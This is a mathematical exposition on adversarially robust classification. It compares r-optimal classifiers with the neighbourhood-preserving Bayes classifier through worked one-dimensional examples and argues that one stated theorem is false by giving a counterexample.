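For Bayes classifiers, uniqueness means that any two of them agree on almost every input. This definition is no use under attack, because two classifiers that differ at a single point can have different astuteness. In the uniform example with r = 0.1, changing the label of the single point 0.8 to −1 in the classifier with threshold 1/2 doesn't affect its accuracy. But the attacker can now move every input between 0.7 and 0.9 onto that point, so astuteness drops from 0.64 to 0.48.

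Other disagreements are harmless because they involve labels outside the attacker's reach, which never affect astuteness. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, the optimal classifier may not be unique even when training uses a strictly convex loss.

Frank's definition separates the two kinds of disagreement. Two r-optimal classifiers are equivalent "up to degeneracy" if any relabelling of the points where they disagree still gives an r-optimal classifier. The r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all r-optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense. It is unique in the gap example because r-optimal classifiers disagree only between 0.35 and 0.4, where the choice of labels doesn't affect r-optimality.

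Frank proves that, for distributions with a density and r above zero, the r-optimal classifier is unique exactly when all r-optimal classifiers get the same share of negative examples wrong, counting both plain errors and successful attacks. In the uniform example, this condition holds below r = 0.207. It fails from that radius onwards because the r-optimal classifiers then include both the constant +1, which gets every negative example wrong, and the constant −1, which gets none wrong.

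Frank works out several other cases on the line:

| Distribution | r-optimal classifier | Where it is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves, equal in weight and width, with different centres | Threshold midway between the centres until r is half the distance between them, then either constant | Below that radius |
| Two bell curves with the same centre, the positive one narrower and taller | Positive on an interval that widens as r grows | At every radius |
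| Densities that are straight lines on [−1, 1], one class twice as common | A threshold that shifts with r until r ≈ 0.225, then the commoner label | Everywhere except r ≈ 0.225 |
| Uniform inputs on [−1, 1], with η jumping from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0 | Any threshold within r of 0 until r = 1/3, then either constant | At no radius above 0 |

As r grows, accuracy changes differently from row to row. With bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, it stays at 84% up to r = 1 and then drops to 50%. With a common centre, accuracy falls gradually, but the loss can still be large. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the classes are equally common, the positive interval extends 1.36 on either side of the centre at r = 0 and 3.57 at r = 1, and accuracy falls from about 66% to 54%.

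In Frank's examples with classes of unequal size, uniqueness often fails at only a few radii, but why this happens is an open problem. Uniqueness in more than one dimension is also an open problem, since some distributions there have no r-optimal classifier with a boundary regular enough for the one-dimensional method. Uniqueness up to degeneracy matters when training with surrogate losses, which are smooth substitutes for counting errors. Frank (2024) proves in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that for distributions with a density, the usual convex losses lead to the lowest adversarial risk exactly when the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

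Kim and Kwon get uniqueness by changing the attack. They replace the hard limit at r with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, for example (distance/r)² for each input the attacker moves. They prove that with two classes, each with a density and a connected support, the classifier that does best against this attacker is unique on the data, except in one degenerate case. It is no longer the r-optimal classifier, because the attacker can move an input any distance by accepting the penalty.

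### Choosing among several

When several classifiers are r-optimal, they can differ in accuracy, and one can choose the most accurate. In the last row of the table, for example, every threshold between −0.3 and 0.3 has an astuteness of 0.525 at r = 0.3. The thresholds at the two ends have an accuracy of 67.5%. The threshold at 0 is also the Bayes classifier and has an accuracy of 75%, so choosing it removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this example.

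Frank also gives an example where a good choice recovers part of the loss. Negative examples, 10% of the data, are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4, and positive examples are spread evenly over the rest of [−1, 1]. The Bayes classifier is always right. Once r reaches 1/8, the constant +1 is r-optimal with astuteness 0.9. But for r between 1/8 and 1/4 the classifier can output −1 on the interval from −1/4 + r to 1/4 − r without any loss of astuteness. This interval is too far from the positive examples for the attacker to push them into it, and too narrow to make any negative example robust. It does make some of them correct when nobody attacks. The gain in accuracy is (1 − 4r)/10, so at r = 1/8 accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. (Frank prints a gain four times as large, which doesn't match the densities in the example.)

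Morris and colleagues recall an earlier result that, as the attack radius r goes to zero, r-optimal classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier whose boundary has the smallest perimeter. This limit can therefore narrow the choice when there are several Bayes classifiers.

Frank bounds the loss of accuracy when the r-optimal classifier has the same boundaries as the Bayes classifier, only shifted. If the region labelled +1 consists of M intervals in both classifiers, no endpoint moves by more than r, and neither class density exceeds K, then the r-optimal classifier is at most 4rMK less accurate than the Bayes classifier. The bound does not apply once a boundary disappears, as happens in the uniform example at r = 0.207. Choosing a different r-optimal classifier does not recover the lost accuracy in that example. Its support is a single interval and its labels are noisy almost everywhere, and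 Frank proves that under these conditions equivalent r-optimal classifiers can differ only at boundary points and at points beyond the attacker's reach. So for every r above 0.207, every r-optimal classifier gives all inputs the same label and is right half the time.

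## Why the r-optimal classifier gives up accuracy where classes are close

The r-optimal classifier can lose accuracy even when labels are perfectly clean, not just when nearly every input has a noisy label, as in the uniform example. If the other class is so close that the classifier can't be robust at some input, labelling that input correctly adds nothing to astuteness. The best label for it is then the one that keeps the classifier robust at nearby inputs, which is the wrong label if those inputs belong to the other class.

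### Three clusters on a line

The example below adds numbers to a picture from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 paper. The data form three clusters, are evenly spread within each, and have no label noise.

| Cluster | Position | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2 to 2.2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 to 7 | +1 | 0.3 |

The Bayes classifier is always right. A and B are only 0.2 apart, while B and C are 3.8 apart.

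Let the attacker's reach be r = 0.5. Robust positive inputs must then be at least 1 away from robust negative ones. B and C are already at least that far apart, but the gap between A and B is only 0.2, so the classifier has to give up robustness on a further stretch of length 0.8. Such a stretch holds 0.16 of the data in A and 0.40 in B, so taking all of it from A sacrifices robustness on the least data. The classifier then stays robust in A only from 0 to 0.2, and the boundary must be at 0.7, which is 0.5 away from both 0.2 and the left edge of B.

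| Inputs | Share of the data | Output | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 to 0.2 | 0.04 | +1 | Right | Right |
| A, 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.10 | +1 | Right | Wrong |
| A, 0.7 to 1 | 0.06 | −1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | 0.50 | −1 | Right | Right |
| C | 0.30 | +1 | Right | Right |

Astuteness is 0.84 and accuracy is 0.94. The 0.16 of the data that doesn't count towards astuteness consists of 0.10 that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can flip, and 0.06 that it mislabels even without an attack.

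A boundary at 1 would avoid those errors, but it would leave every input in B below 1.5 vulnerable. Astuteness would then be 0.75, the most that any Bayes classifier achieves at this radius. Each shift of the boundary by 0.1 to the left makes another 0.05 of the data robust in B and another 0.02 vulnerable in A. It also mislabels another 0.02 of the data, but this doesn't affect astuteness because those inputs were already vulnerable. At 0.7 all of B is robust, so moving the boundary further left would gain nothing. Compared with a boundary at 1, a boundary at 0.7 lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points and raises astuteness by 9.

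At r = 1, no part of A can be robust unless the classifier gives up robustness on much of B. Points with different labels must be at least 2 apart for both to be robust, and even the far end of A is 1.2 from B. The best astuteness is 0.80, from B and C together. To keep B robust, the classifier must output −1 from 0.2 upwards, which mislabels four fifths of A. The labels between 0 and 0.2 don't affect astuteness, so r-optimal classifiers can differ there, and their accuracy ranges from 0.80 to 0.84.

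### Which class gives way

The classifier trims A at r = 0.5 because A has less data per unit of length next to the gap than B, not because A is the smaller cluster. Suppose A still holds 0.2 of the data, but all of it lies between 0.9 and 1. At r = 0.15 the classifier needs an extra 0.1 of separation. Taking it from A would lose all 0.2 of A's data, while taking it from B would lose 0.05, so the classifier now trims B.

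The loss from trimming B grows with r, and at r = 0.3 it reaches 0.2, the same as the loss from giving up A entirely. The r-optimal classifier's accuracy is about 0.95 just below that radius and drops to 0.80 just above it, where protecting B requires the output −1 on all of A. An abrupt fall like the one in the uniform example therefore doesn't require label noise either.

With noisy labels, though, the erased regions can be much wider than r. Erasing a region loses little accuracy if η stays close to 1/2 there. Suppose η differs from 1/2 by about h^β across a region of width h, where β describes how smoothly η varies. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, erasing the region then adds less error than keeping it for widths up to about r^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1, this width is √r, as in their worst-case distributions. At r = 0.01, it is ten times the attacker's reach, ignoring constants.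 But with clean labels, the accuracy lost is proportional to the region's width, so only regions about as narrow as r are worth erasing.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the most robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with the same spread. This classifier is the Bayes classifier for a problem in which the classes are more unequal in size than they really are. The effect disappears when the classes are equally common, because there is no imbalance to exaggerate.

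With the classes centred at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 in each, and 20% of the data positive, the Bayes boundary is at 0.69. At r = 0.5 the formula doubles the imbalance term, which moves the boundary to 1.39, past the centre of the positive class. Overall accuracy falls only from 88.8% to 86.3%, but accuracy on positive examples falls from 62% to 35%. Overall accuracy can therefore greatly understate the loss on part of the data. The same is true of the three clusters, where accuracy is 0.94 at r = 0.5 even though 30% of A is misclassified.

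A more flexible model would not recover this accuracy, because the r-optimal classifier is already the best of all possible classifiers, however complicated. Morris and colleagues recall Nakkiran's earlier proposal that robust training loses accuracy because the available classifiers are too simple. That may explain some losses in practice.

### When accuracy starts to fall

In the original three-cluster example, astuteness begins to fall at r = 0.1, when the gap between A and B is exactly 2r. The r-optimal boundary is at 1.2 − r, so it doesn't enter A until r exceeds 0.2, the full width of the gap. Between r = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the classifier therefore still classifies every unaltered input correctly, although its astuteness is below 1. From r = 0.2 to r = 0.6, accuracy is 1.04 − 0.2r and astuteness is 1.04 − 0.4r.

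The same holds whenever labels are clean and differently labelled inputs are at least some distance D apart. For any r below D, at least one r-optimal classifier is perfectly accurate. We can build one from any r-optimal classifier by keeping its labels on the protected balls of radius r around the inputs it gets robustly right. Any other input is at least D from every input of the opposite class, so it lies outside that class's protected balls. The new classifier can therefore label it correctly without making any of the kept inputs less robust.

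Chowdhury and Urner show how much accuracy an r-optimal classifier can lose once r is larger than D. In their example, half the data lies at one point with label +1 and half at another with label −1, and the points are less than r apart. The Bayes classifier has accuracy 1 and astuteness 0. Every r-optimal classifier is constant near the two points, so it has accuracy 1/2 and astuteness 1/2. They also state that, even for separable data, a radius only slightly too large can make the Bayes and r-optimal classifiers disagree on half the data. With two points, this is true of only some r-optimal classifiers. If r is between half the distance and the full distance, a constant classifier is r-optimal, but so is one that labels both points correctly and is robust at only one of them. Breaking the tie in favour of accuracy removes the disagreement.

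They also prove that an r-optimal classifier loses at most as much accuracy as the share of inputs within r of a Bayes classifier's boundary. This follows because an r-optimal classifier is at least as accurate as it is astute, and at least as astute as any Bayes classifier, whose astuteness is below its accuracy by at most that share. The actual loss can be much smaller than this limit. In the three-cluster example at r = 0.5, using the Bayes boundary at 1, the limit is 0.25 and the loss is 0.06.

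Frank proves that if data on the line have clean labels and a continuous, positive density over an interval, some r-optimal classifier has all its boundaries within r of a point where the true label changes. The theorem limits how far a boundary moves but doesn't stop it from disappearing, so the classifier can still mislabel a whole region.

### A radius that is too small

Choosing a small r can remove the conflict. In the three-cluster example with r = 0.1, the r-optimal classifier puts the boundary between A and B at 1.1, and its accuracy and astuteness are both 1.

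The problem is now at C. An r-optimal classifier only has to output −1 up to 2.3 and +1 from 5.9 to 7.1, so it can put the boundary between B and C anywhere from 2.3 to 5.9. If the boundary is at 5.9, an input at the left edge of C has a robustness radius of just 0.1. A boundary halfway between the clusters, at 4.1, would be 1.9 away from both. Astuteness at r = 0.1 is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the two classifiers. But an attacker with a reach of 1 can flip every input in C below 6.9, or 27% of all the data, when the boundary is at 5.9, and none in C when it is at 4.1.

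The same attacker can't push any input across a boundary at 4.1. However, no single radius secures a margin of 1.9 between B and C without reducing accuracy on A. Requiring r = 1.9 would force the boundary to 4.1, but protecting B at that radius means outputting −1 on all of A, which lowers overall accuracy to 0.80.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri make this argument against using a single radius for all inputs. They call such a radius artificial because the distance between classes may vary across the data. A large radius reduces accuracy where classes are close, and a small one gives less robustness than possible where they are far apart. Their target, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, puts the boundaries at 1.1 and 4.1, halfway across each gap.

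Chowdhury and Urner independently reached a similar conclusion, using an example with four points in the plane. The two points on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, have different labels, and so do the two on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for both accuracy and astuteness at r = 0.1. But it passes 0.1 from the lower point on the right, where a boundary that bends upwards could stay 0.55 from both points.

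### If the attacker really can move every input by r

The argument for the r-optimal classifier is that astuteness is the accuracy its users will see under attack. Wang and colleagues argue that astuteness is a more appropriate measure than accuracy for anyone who cares about both correctness and robustness. In the three-cluster example at r = 1, the r-optimal classifier is right on 80% of inputs under attack, and no Bayes classifier is right on more than 40%. If every input arrives after an attack, users never see the Bayes classifier's perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the r-optimal classifier has to lose accuracy on A to protect B.

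The same reasoning answers the complaint about C. If the attacker can move a point by at most 0.1, the part of C's 1.9 margin beyond 0.1 adds no protection.

This defence holds only if the attacker is always present and r is known. The objection about accuracy applies only if some inputs arrive unaltered, and the objection about wasted robustness applies only if an attack may go further than planned.

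Suppose the attacker is present for only a share p of inputs, but r = 0.5 is known. The r-optimal classifier is right on 0.94 − 0.10p of inputs, and the most astute Bayes classifier on 1 − 0.25p, so the r-optimal classifier is better only if p is above 40%. At r = 1, with ties broken in favour of accuracy, it is better if p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The second premise matters more in this example. The table gives the share of inputs each classifier gets right when the attacker's real reach differs from the reach the classifier was designed for. The boundary between B and C is at 4.1 throughout.

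| Design radius | Boundary between A and B | No attack | Reach 0.1 | Reach 0.5 | Reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A classifier designed for r = 0.1 but attacked with a reach of 1 scores 43 points lower than the best classifier for that attack. One designed for r = 1 but attacked with a reach of 0.1 scores 18 points lower than the best. Someone who is unsure of r and fears large attacks might therefore prefer the classifier in the bottom row, even though it gives up most of A.

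Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that practitioners typically set r before training. The argument for giving up accuracy where classes are close is strong when a physical limit on the attack determines r, but much weaker when r is a guess, because astuteness at the guessed radius is then not the accuracy the classifier will have in practice.

Even when both premises hold, a learner may have to choose between the two goals. Zhang and colleagues study how well a rule can do under attack if its ordinary excess error must stay below a set limit. They find that for some attack sizes, a rule's ordinary error and its error under attack can't both fall at their best possible rates.

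### As the radius shrinks

If r is small enough, the r-optimal classifier should be close to the Bayes classifier. Earlier results showed that the total volume on which the two disagree goes to zero as r does, but this still allows a small region of wrong labels far from the true boundary. In *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Morris and Murray (2024) rule this out within any bounded region by proving that the greatest distance from a point that one classifier labels +1 to the nearest point that the other labels +1 also goes to zero.

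The proof compares the gains and losses from relabelling part of a ball. Suppose the density of negative examples exceeds that of positive examples by at least δ throughout a ball, but an r-optimal classifier outputs +1 somewhere inside. Changing those labels to −1 gains at least δ per unit of volume, and creates new exposure to attack only in a thin shell around the ball's surface, whose volume is proportional to r. Because the classifier is already optimal, the gain can't exceed the loss, so when r is small the region labelled +1 inside the ball must also be small. Repeating the argument on smaller balls shows that none of this region is left near the centre.

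The theorem assumes that both class densities are continuous and bounded, and that the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. To get a rate of convergence, Morris and Murray also assume that the difference between the densities is smooth and has a nonzero slope wherever it crosses zero. The distance between the classifiers is then at most of order r^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. This is very slow in ten dimensions, where r must shrink by a factor of 4,096 to halve the bound. Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be of order r, and later bounds by Morris and colleagues, of order √r and r, are much closer to that.

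The three clusters don't meet these assumptions, because their densities jump at the edges and the Bayes classifier is unspecified in the gaps. Smoothing the edges would fix only the first problem. When there are several Bayes classifiers, Morris and Murray prove only that the positive region ends up between the smallest and the largest region that a Bayes classifier can label +1. The boundary between B and C can therefore end up anywhere in the gap, including at the edge of C. As r shrinks to zero, the classifier regains the accuracy lost on A, but the robustness guaranteed at the edge of C also shrinks to zero.

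## The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier

No single radius guarantees both full accuracy on A and the 1.9 of room available to C, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define their classifier without a radius. It agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur, and elsewhere it assigns the Bayes label of the nearest such point.

To write this as a formula, split the support into two sets:

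M₊ = the points of the support with η(x) ≥ 1/2,

M₋ = the points of the support with η(x) < 1/2.

Let d(x, M) be the distance from x to the nearest point of M, or the limit of such distances if no point is nearest. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is

g\*(x) = +1 if d(x, M₊) ≤ d(x, M₋), and −1 otherwise.

This formula depends only on the positions of the two sets. The r-optimal classifier also depends on how much data lies in each part of the support and how far η is from 1/2.

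In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Adaptive Robustness*, an earlier version of the paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) motivate the idea with pictures of animals. Dogs look more like cats than like aeroplanes, so a good classifier should leave a wider margin between dogs and aeroplanes than between dogs and cats.

The distribution from their simulations shows the same thing in the plane. Inputs with Bayes label +1 lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and inputs with Bayes label −1 lie on a circle of radius 0.2 around the point (0.5, 0). A fifth of the observed labels are wrong. A point between the circles, at distance a from the origin and b from (0.5, 0), is 1 − a from the large circle and b − 0.2 from the small one. These distances are equal when a + b = 1.2, so the boundary of g\* is an ellipse. It passes 0.15 from the input (1, 0), where the circles are close, and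 0.65 from (−1, 0), where they are far apart.

### Half the distance to the other class

In both places the boundary lies exactly halfway to the other circle. In general, the robustness radius of g\* at an input is at least half the input's distance to the opposite class.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose an input x has Bayes label +1 and lies at distance D from M₋, and an attacker moves it to a point x′ less than D/2 away. Then x′ is less than D/2 from M₊, because x belongs to M₊. It is also more than D/2 from M₋, since otherwise x would be less than D from M₋. So g\* still outputs +1 at x′. The argument for inputs with label −1 is the same.

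The actual radius can be larger than D/2, because other inputs of the same class may move the boundary further away, but it can't be larger than D, the distance at which the opposite class begins.

Can a different classifier do better and still be fully accurate? At some inputs it can, but never at both members of a closest pair. Suppose the classes are a distance D apart, and that u and v are inputs from opposite classes at exactly this distance. Let f be any classifier that labels both correctly. If its radii at u and v added up to more than D, some point on the straight line between them would lie within both radii, and f would have to give that point both labels. So the two radii add up to at most D, and they can't both exceed D/2, which is what g\* guarantees to each. (A classifier can have perfect accuracy and still mislabel u itself, because a single point may have probability zero.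 But then there are correctly labelled inputs arbitrarily close to u, so the radius at u is zero.)

The table applies the guarantee to the edges of the three clusters, with the boundaries of g\* at 1.1 and 4.1. The table's last column lists a region that the next subsection defines.

| Input | Distance to the other class | Guaranteed radius | Actual radius | Neighbourhood region V_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
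| 0 (left edge of A) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | below 0.6 |
| 1 (right edge of A) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | below 1.1 |
| 1.2 (left edge of B) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 2.2 (right edge of B) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
| 6 (left edge of C) | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | above 4.1 |
| 7 (right edge of C) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | above 4.6 |

g\* has accuracy 1, but its astuteness at r = 0.5 is only 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the r-optimal classifier and 0.75 for a fully accurate classifier with its boundary at 1. g\* splits the gap between A and B evenly, although assigning the whole gap to B would protect more data.

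### The regions V_x and Theorem 4

Astuteness at a fixed radius is not the score that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri have in mind for g\*. They replace the ball around each input by a region that depends on where the other class is. For an input x with η(x) > 1/2, the neighbourhood region is

V_x = all x′ that are closer to x than to any point of the support with η ≤ 1/2.

If η(x) < 1/2, x is compared with the points where η ≥ 1/2. Ties, the points where η = 1/2, are therefore included in the comparison for both classes, although g\* labels them +1. If x is itself a tie, V_x contains only x; Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri see no point in requiring robustness there.

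These regions needn't be balls, or even symmetric. In the table, the region around the input 2.2 extends 0.6 to the left, towards A, and 1.9 to the right, towards C. For the input (−1, 0) in the two-circle example, the region is everything on one side of a hyperbola.

The definition of astuteness carries over. For a collection of regions U, one region U_x for each input x, the astuteness A_U(f) is the probability that f outputs the observed label y at x and throughout U_x. Theorem 4 in the paper states that

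A_V(g\*) = the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

The equation holds because any point of V_x is closer to x than to the opposite class. It is therefore closer to x's own class than to the opposite one, so g\* gives it the same label as x. Requiring g\* to give the same label throughout V_x thus adds no errors to those the Bayes classifier already makes. In the example with two circles, both sides of the equation are 0.8.

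This is why robustness and accuracy don't conflict under the new score. But that is largely due to the choice of regions, since V_x leaves out every point that would create a conflict. For the three clusters, A_V(g\*) is 1, yet the attacker with a reach of 0.5 still flips 28% of the inputs. The theorem is useful if the true label plausibly changes about halfway between the classes, but much less useful if the attacker can move every input by 0.5 without changing its true label.

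The earlier version of the paper presents V_x less directly. It calls a collection of regions neighbourhood-preserving if every point in each region is closer to that region's own input than to any opposite or tied input. It proves that g\* has the best possible astuteness for every such collection, so a single classifier is optimal for infinitely many collections. V_x would be the largest such region, except that the earlier version requires closed regions and V_x excludes its own boundary.

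### When the two targets agree

If the data are r-separated, every input is more than 2r from the opposite class. The half-distance guarantee then implies that no attacker with reach r can flip any prediction of g\*. So g\* has astuteness 1 at radius r and is r-optimal.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had already proved this result, using the same rule without the name. They write the rule for two classes as the sign of

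f(x) = (d(x, M₋) − d(x, M₊)) / 2r.

On positive data f is at least 1, and on negative data it is at most −1. Moving an input by r changes f by at most 1, so an attacker can bring f to zero but not past it. With more than two classes, the rule outputs the label of the nearest class, and the proof works the same way. The rule resembles 1-NN, but it measures distance to whole classes rather than to training examples, so the two coincide only in the limit of infinite data.

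Dividing by 2r doesn't change the sign of f, so the classifier is the same for every r. It is therefore r-optimal at every radius for which the data are r-separated, and we can choose it without knowing the attack radius. Other classifiers are also r-optimal at these radii. In the three-cluster example, the boundary between B and C can lie almost anywhere in the gap.

The agreement still holds with noisy labels if the regions with different Bayes labels are more than 2r apart. In that case g\* is robust at every input, so its astuteness equals the Bayes accuracy, which no classifier can exceed. In the example with two circles, this condition holds for every r below 0.15.

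So the targets can differ only when inputs with different Bayes labels come within 2r of each other. In the three-cluster example, r = 0.15 is the first radius at which they disagree about something other than a free choice. The r-optimal classifier has its boundary at 1.05 and an astuteness of 0.98, while g\* still has its boundary at 1.1 and an astuteness of 0.965. Both are still fully accurate.

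The r-optimal classifier and g\* can still coincide when the classes come within 2r of each other. For uniform inputs with η(x) = x, the classes touch at 1/2, and g\* is the threshold at that point. This threshold is also r-optimal until r ≈ 0.207, beyond which the constant classifiers do better.

### Theorem 5 and a counterexample

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe g\* as the most robust classifier that matches the Bayes accuracy, and Theorem 5 is meant to make this precise. According to the theorem, if A_U(f) equals the Bayes accuracy for a classifier f and a collection of regions U, then V_x cannot be a strict subset of U_x for every x. Such a classifier might be robust on regions larger than V_x at some inputs, but not at every input.

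The uniform example contradicts this. For an input x above 1/2, the region V_x consists of the points that are closer to x than to 1/2, so on the left it stops at

(x + 1/2)/2,

halfway between x and the boundary. For x = 0.9 it stops at 0.7. But the threshold classifier outputs +1 all the way down to 1/2. So let U_x be everything above 1/2 for each x above 1/2, and everything below 1/2 for each x below it. For the tied input 1/2 itself, let U_x be everything from 1/2 upwards. Each of these regions is strictly larger than V_x, and the threshold is constant on every one of them. Its astuteness over U is still 3/4, the Bayes accuracy.

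Theorem 5 is therefore false as stated. It would still be false if the regions had to be closed, as in the earlier version, because U_x can stop slightly short of 1/2. For x = 0.9, U_x can be everything from 0.6 upwards. The theorem can also fail when the labels are clean and there is a gap between the classes. In the three-cluster example, the region of the input 0 stops at 0.6, although the boundary is at 1.1.

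One step of the proof in the appendix is wrong. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri argue that if U_x is strictly larger than V_x, it must overlap the region of some input with the opposite label, and that f can't be robust on two overlapping regions with different labels. The second claim is right, but the first doesn't follow. A point z that lies in U_x but not in V_x is at least as close to some opposite or tied point as it is to x. This doesn't put z in an opposite region, because a different input from x's own class may be even closer. In the uniform example with x = 0.9 and z = 0.6, the tied point 1/2 is closer to z than x is, but z is itself an input with Bayes label +1.

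### What remains of maximality

A weaker statement is still true. Suppose that every U_x contains V_x and that the astuteness of f over U equals the Bayes accuracy. Then, except for a set of inputs x with total probability zero, U_x contains no point that is strictly closer to the opposite class than to both x's own class and any tie.

To see why, let x be positive and let z be strictly closer to the negative class. Some negative input v is closer to z than any positive or tied input, so z belongs to V_v. For the same reason, z belongs to the corresponding set for every input close enough to v, and these inputs together have positive probability because v is in the support. To reach the Bayes accuracy, f must be robust and agree with the Bayes label at almost every input that isn't tied, so f must output −1 at z. If U_x contained z, f couldn't be robust at x with the label +1.

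So f and g\* agree everywhere except possibly at points that are equally close to both classes, or at least as close to a tie as to either class. The regions V_x therefore determine the classifier, even though they are not the largest possible. Each region can be enlarged until it contains every point that g\* labels like x, but any further enlargement would be negligible.

This surviving statement applies only to classifiers that are robust on all the regions V_x, and a classifier can be fully accurate without meeting that condition. Moving the boundary between B and C from 4.1 to 3.3 gives such a classifier. Every input in B is at most 1.1 from the boundary on its left and at least 1.1 from the new boundary on its right, so no input in B loses any robustness radius. The radii in A don't change, and every input in C gains 0.8. The radius at the left edge of C rises from 1.9 to 2.7, so an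 attacker with a reach of 2.2, who could previously flip 30% of C, can no longer flip any of it.

So if robustness means the robustness radius, g\* is not the most robust of the accurate classifiers, and it can even be improved at some inputs without loss at others. This is possible because the nearest oppositely labelled input to the edge of C is the right edge of B, but the nearest one to the right edge of B is in A. B's radius is already limited on the left, so the extra room on the right doesn't increase it.

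That room does matter if the attacker can only push inputs to the right. Unlike a radius, the regions V_x take direction into account. With the boundary at 3.3, an input at 2.2 changes its label after a push of 1.1 to the right, compared with 1.9 under g\*. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call g\* a local maximum of robustness among the most accurate classifiers, which is fair if one measures robustness by regions that can grow as far as the boundary.

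### Data without gaps

g\* can differ from the Bayes classifier only outside the support. If the support is the whole space, g\* is the Bayes classifier. This is true for two normal distributions, for example, however rare the inputs between them are.

The target then has every weakness of the Bayes classifier. In the oscillating example that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri used against the earliest target, g\* makes the same predictions on [0, 1] as the Bayes classifier, so its astuteness is also 0 and the example counts against their later target too. A_V(g\*) doesn't reflect this problem. It still equals the Bayes accuracy of about 82%, because the regions V_x shrink along with the waves.

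### A stray cluster

Because g\* does not depend on the amount of data in each cluster, a very small cluster can move the classifier's boundary a long way. Suppose 0.001 of the data moves from B to 5.9, just to the left of C, and keeps the label −1. Everything between B and C is now closer to negative data than to C, except for the last 0.05 before C, so the boundary moves from 4.1 to 5.95.

| | Without the stray cluster | With the stray cluster |
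|---|---|---|
| Radius of g\* at the left edge of C | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of g\* | 1 | 1 |
| Astuteness of g\* at r = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.584 |
| Accuracy of the r-optimal classifier for r = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.939 |
| Astuteness of the r-optimal classifier for r = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.839 |

The r-optimal classifier for r = 0.5 labels the whole area +1, including the stray cluster, because being robust on the cluster would mean giving up robustness on 90% of C. It therefore loses 0.001 of both accuracy and astuteness, whereas g\* loses almost 14 points of astuteness because of the same 0.001 of the data.

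Any positive probability mass on the stray cluster, even a billionth, has the same effect on g\*. Two distributions that no realistic sample could tell apart can therefore have very different neighbourhood-preserving classifiers. Even if the cluster has mass 0.001, a training set of 1,000 examples contains no points from it 37% of the time.

Most of this loss comes from requiring full accuracy, not from how g\* divides the gap. If a classifier labels the stray cluster correctly, an attacker with a reach of 0.5 can flip the labels of inputs in C up to 6.4, which are 0.12 of the data. Under g\*, the attacker can flip 0.135 of the data. Even if an accurate classifier assigned −1 only to a tiny patch around 5.9, the radius at the edge of C would be at most 0.1.

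How bad this is depends on what the stray inputs are. Ordinary labelling mistakes inside C do no harm, because η stays above 1/2 there and the Bayes label doesn't change. Errors do harm when they land where no other data occur, as when corrupted measurements all carry the same wrong label. But if the stray inputs are genuine, such as cases of a rare disease whose symptoms resemble those of healthy patients, the r-optimal classifier gets every one of them wrong, with little effect on its astuteness.

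### Classes that interleave

The definition of g\* also has a technical gap. An input x with Bayes label −1 is at distance zero from M₋, so g\* labels it correctly if its distance from M₊ is more than zero. But if positive inputs lie arbitrarily close to x, both distances are zero, and the formula's tie-breaking rule mislabels x as +1.

This can happen on a large share of the data. Suppose half of the inputs are spread uniformly over [0, 1] and labelled −1, and the other half are rational numbers between 0 and 1, each with positive probability, labelled +1. A uniformly drawn number is rational with probability zero, so the Bayes classifier can output +1 on rational numbers and −1 on everything else, and be right with probability one. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point in [0, 1], so g\* outputs +1 everywhere and is right half the time.

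The example also works without putting probability on single points. In this version, the inputs are distributed uniformly over [0, 1]. We remove the middle quarter, then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then an interval of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces after that, and so on. The removed intervals have total length 1/2, and the remaining set also has length 1/2 but contains no interval. If the removed part is positive and the rest negative, every negative input has positive inputs arbitrarily close to it, and g\* again outputs +1 everywhere. Swapping the labels makes g\* fully accurate, so its accuracy here depends heavily on an arbitrary rule for ties.

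The proof of Theorem 4 starts from the claim that g\* and the Bayes classifier agree on the support, which is false in these examples. The regions V_x of the negative inputs are empty here, so they don't contain x. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define astuteness both in words and with a formula, and the two definitions disagree in this case. The formula requires the right label only at the points of V_x, so an empty region counts as a success and A_V(g\*) is 1. The definition in words also requires the right label at x, which makes A_V(g\*) 1/2. Either way, g\* is less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

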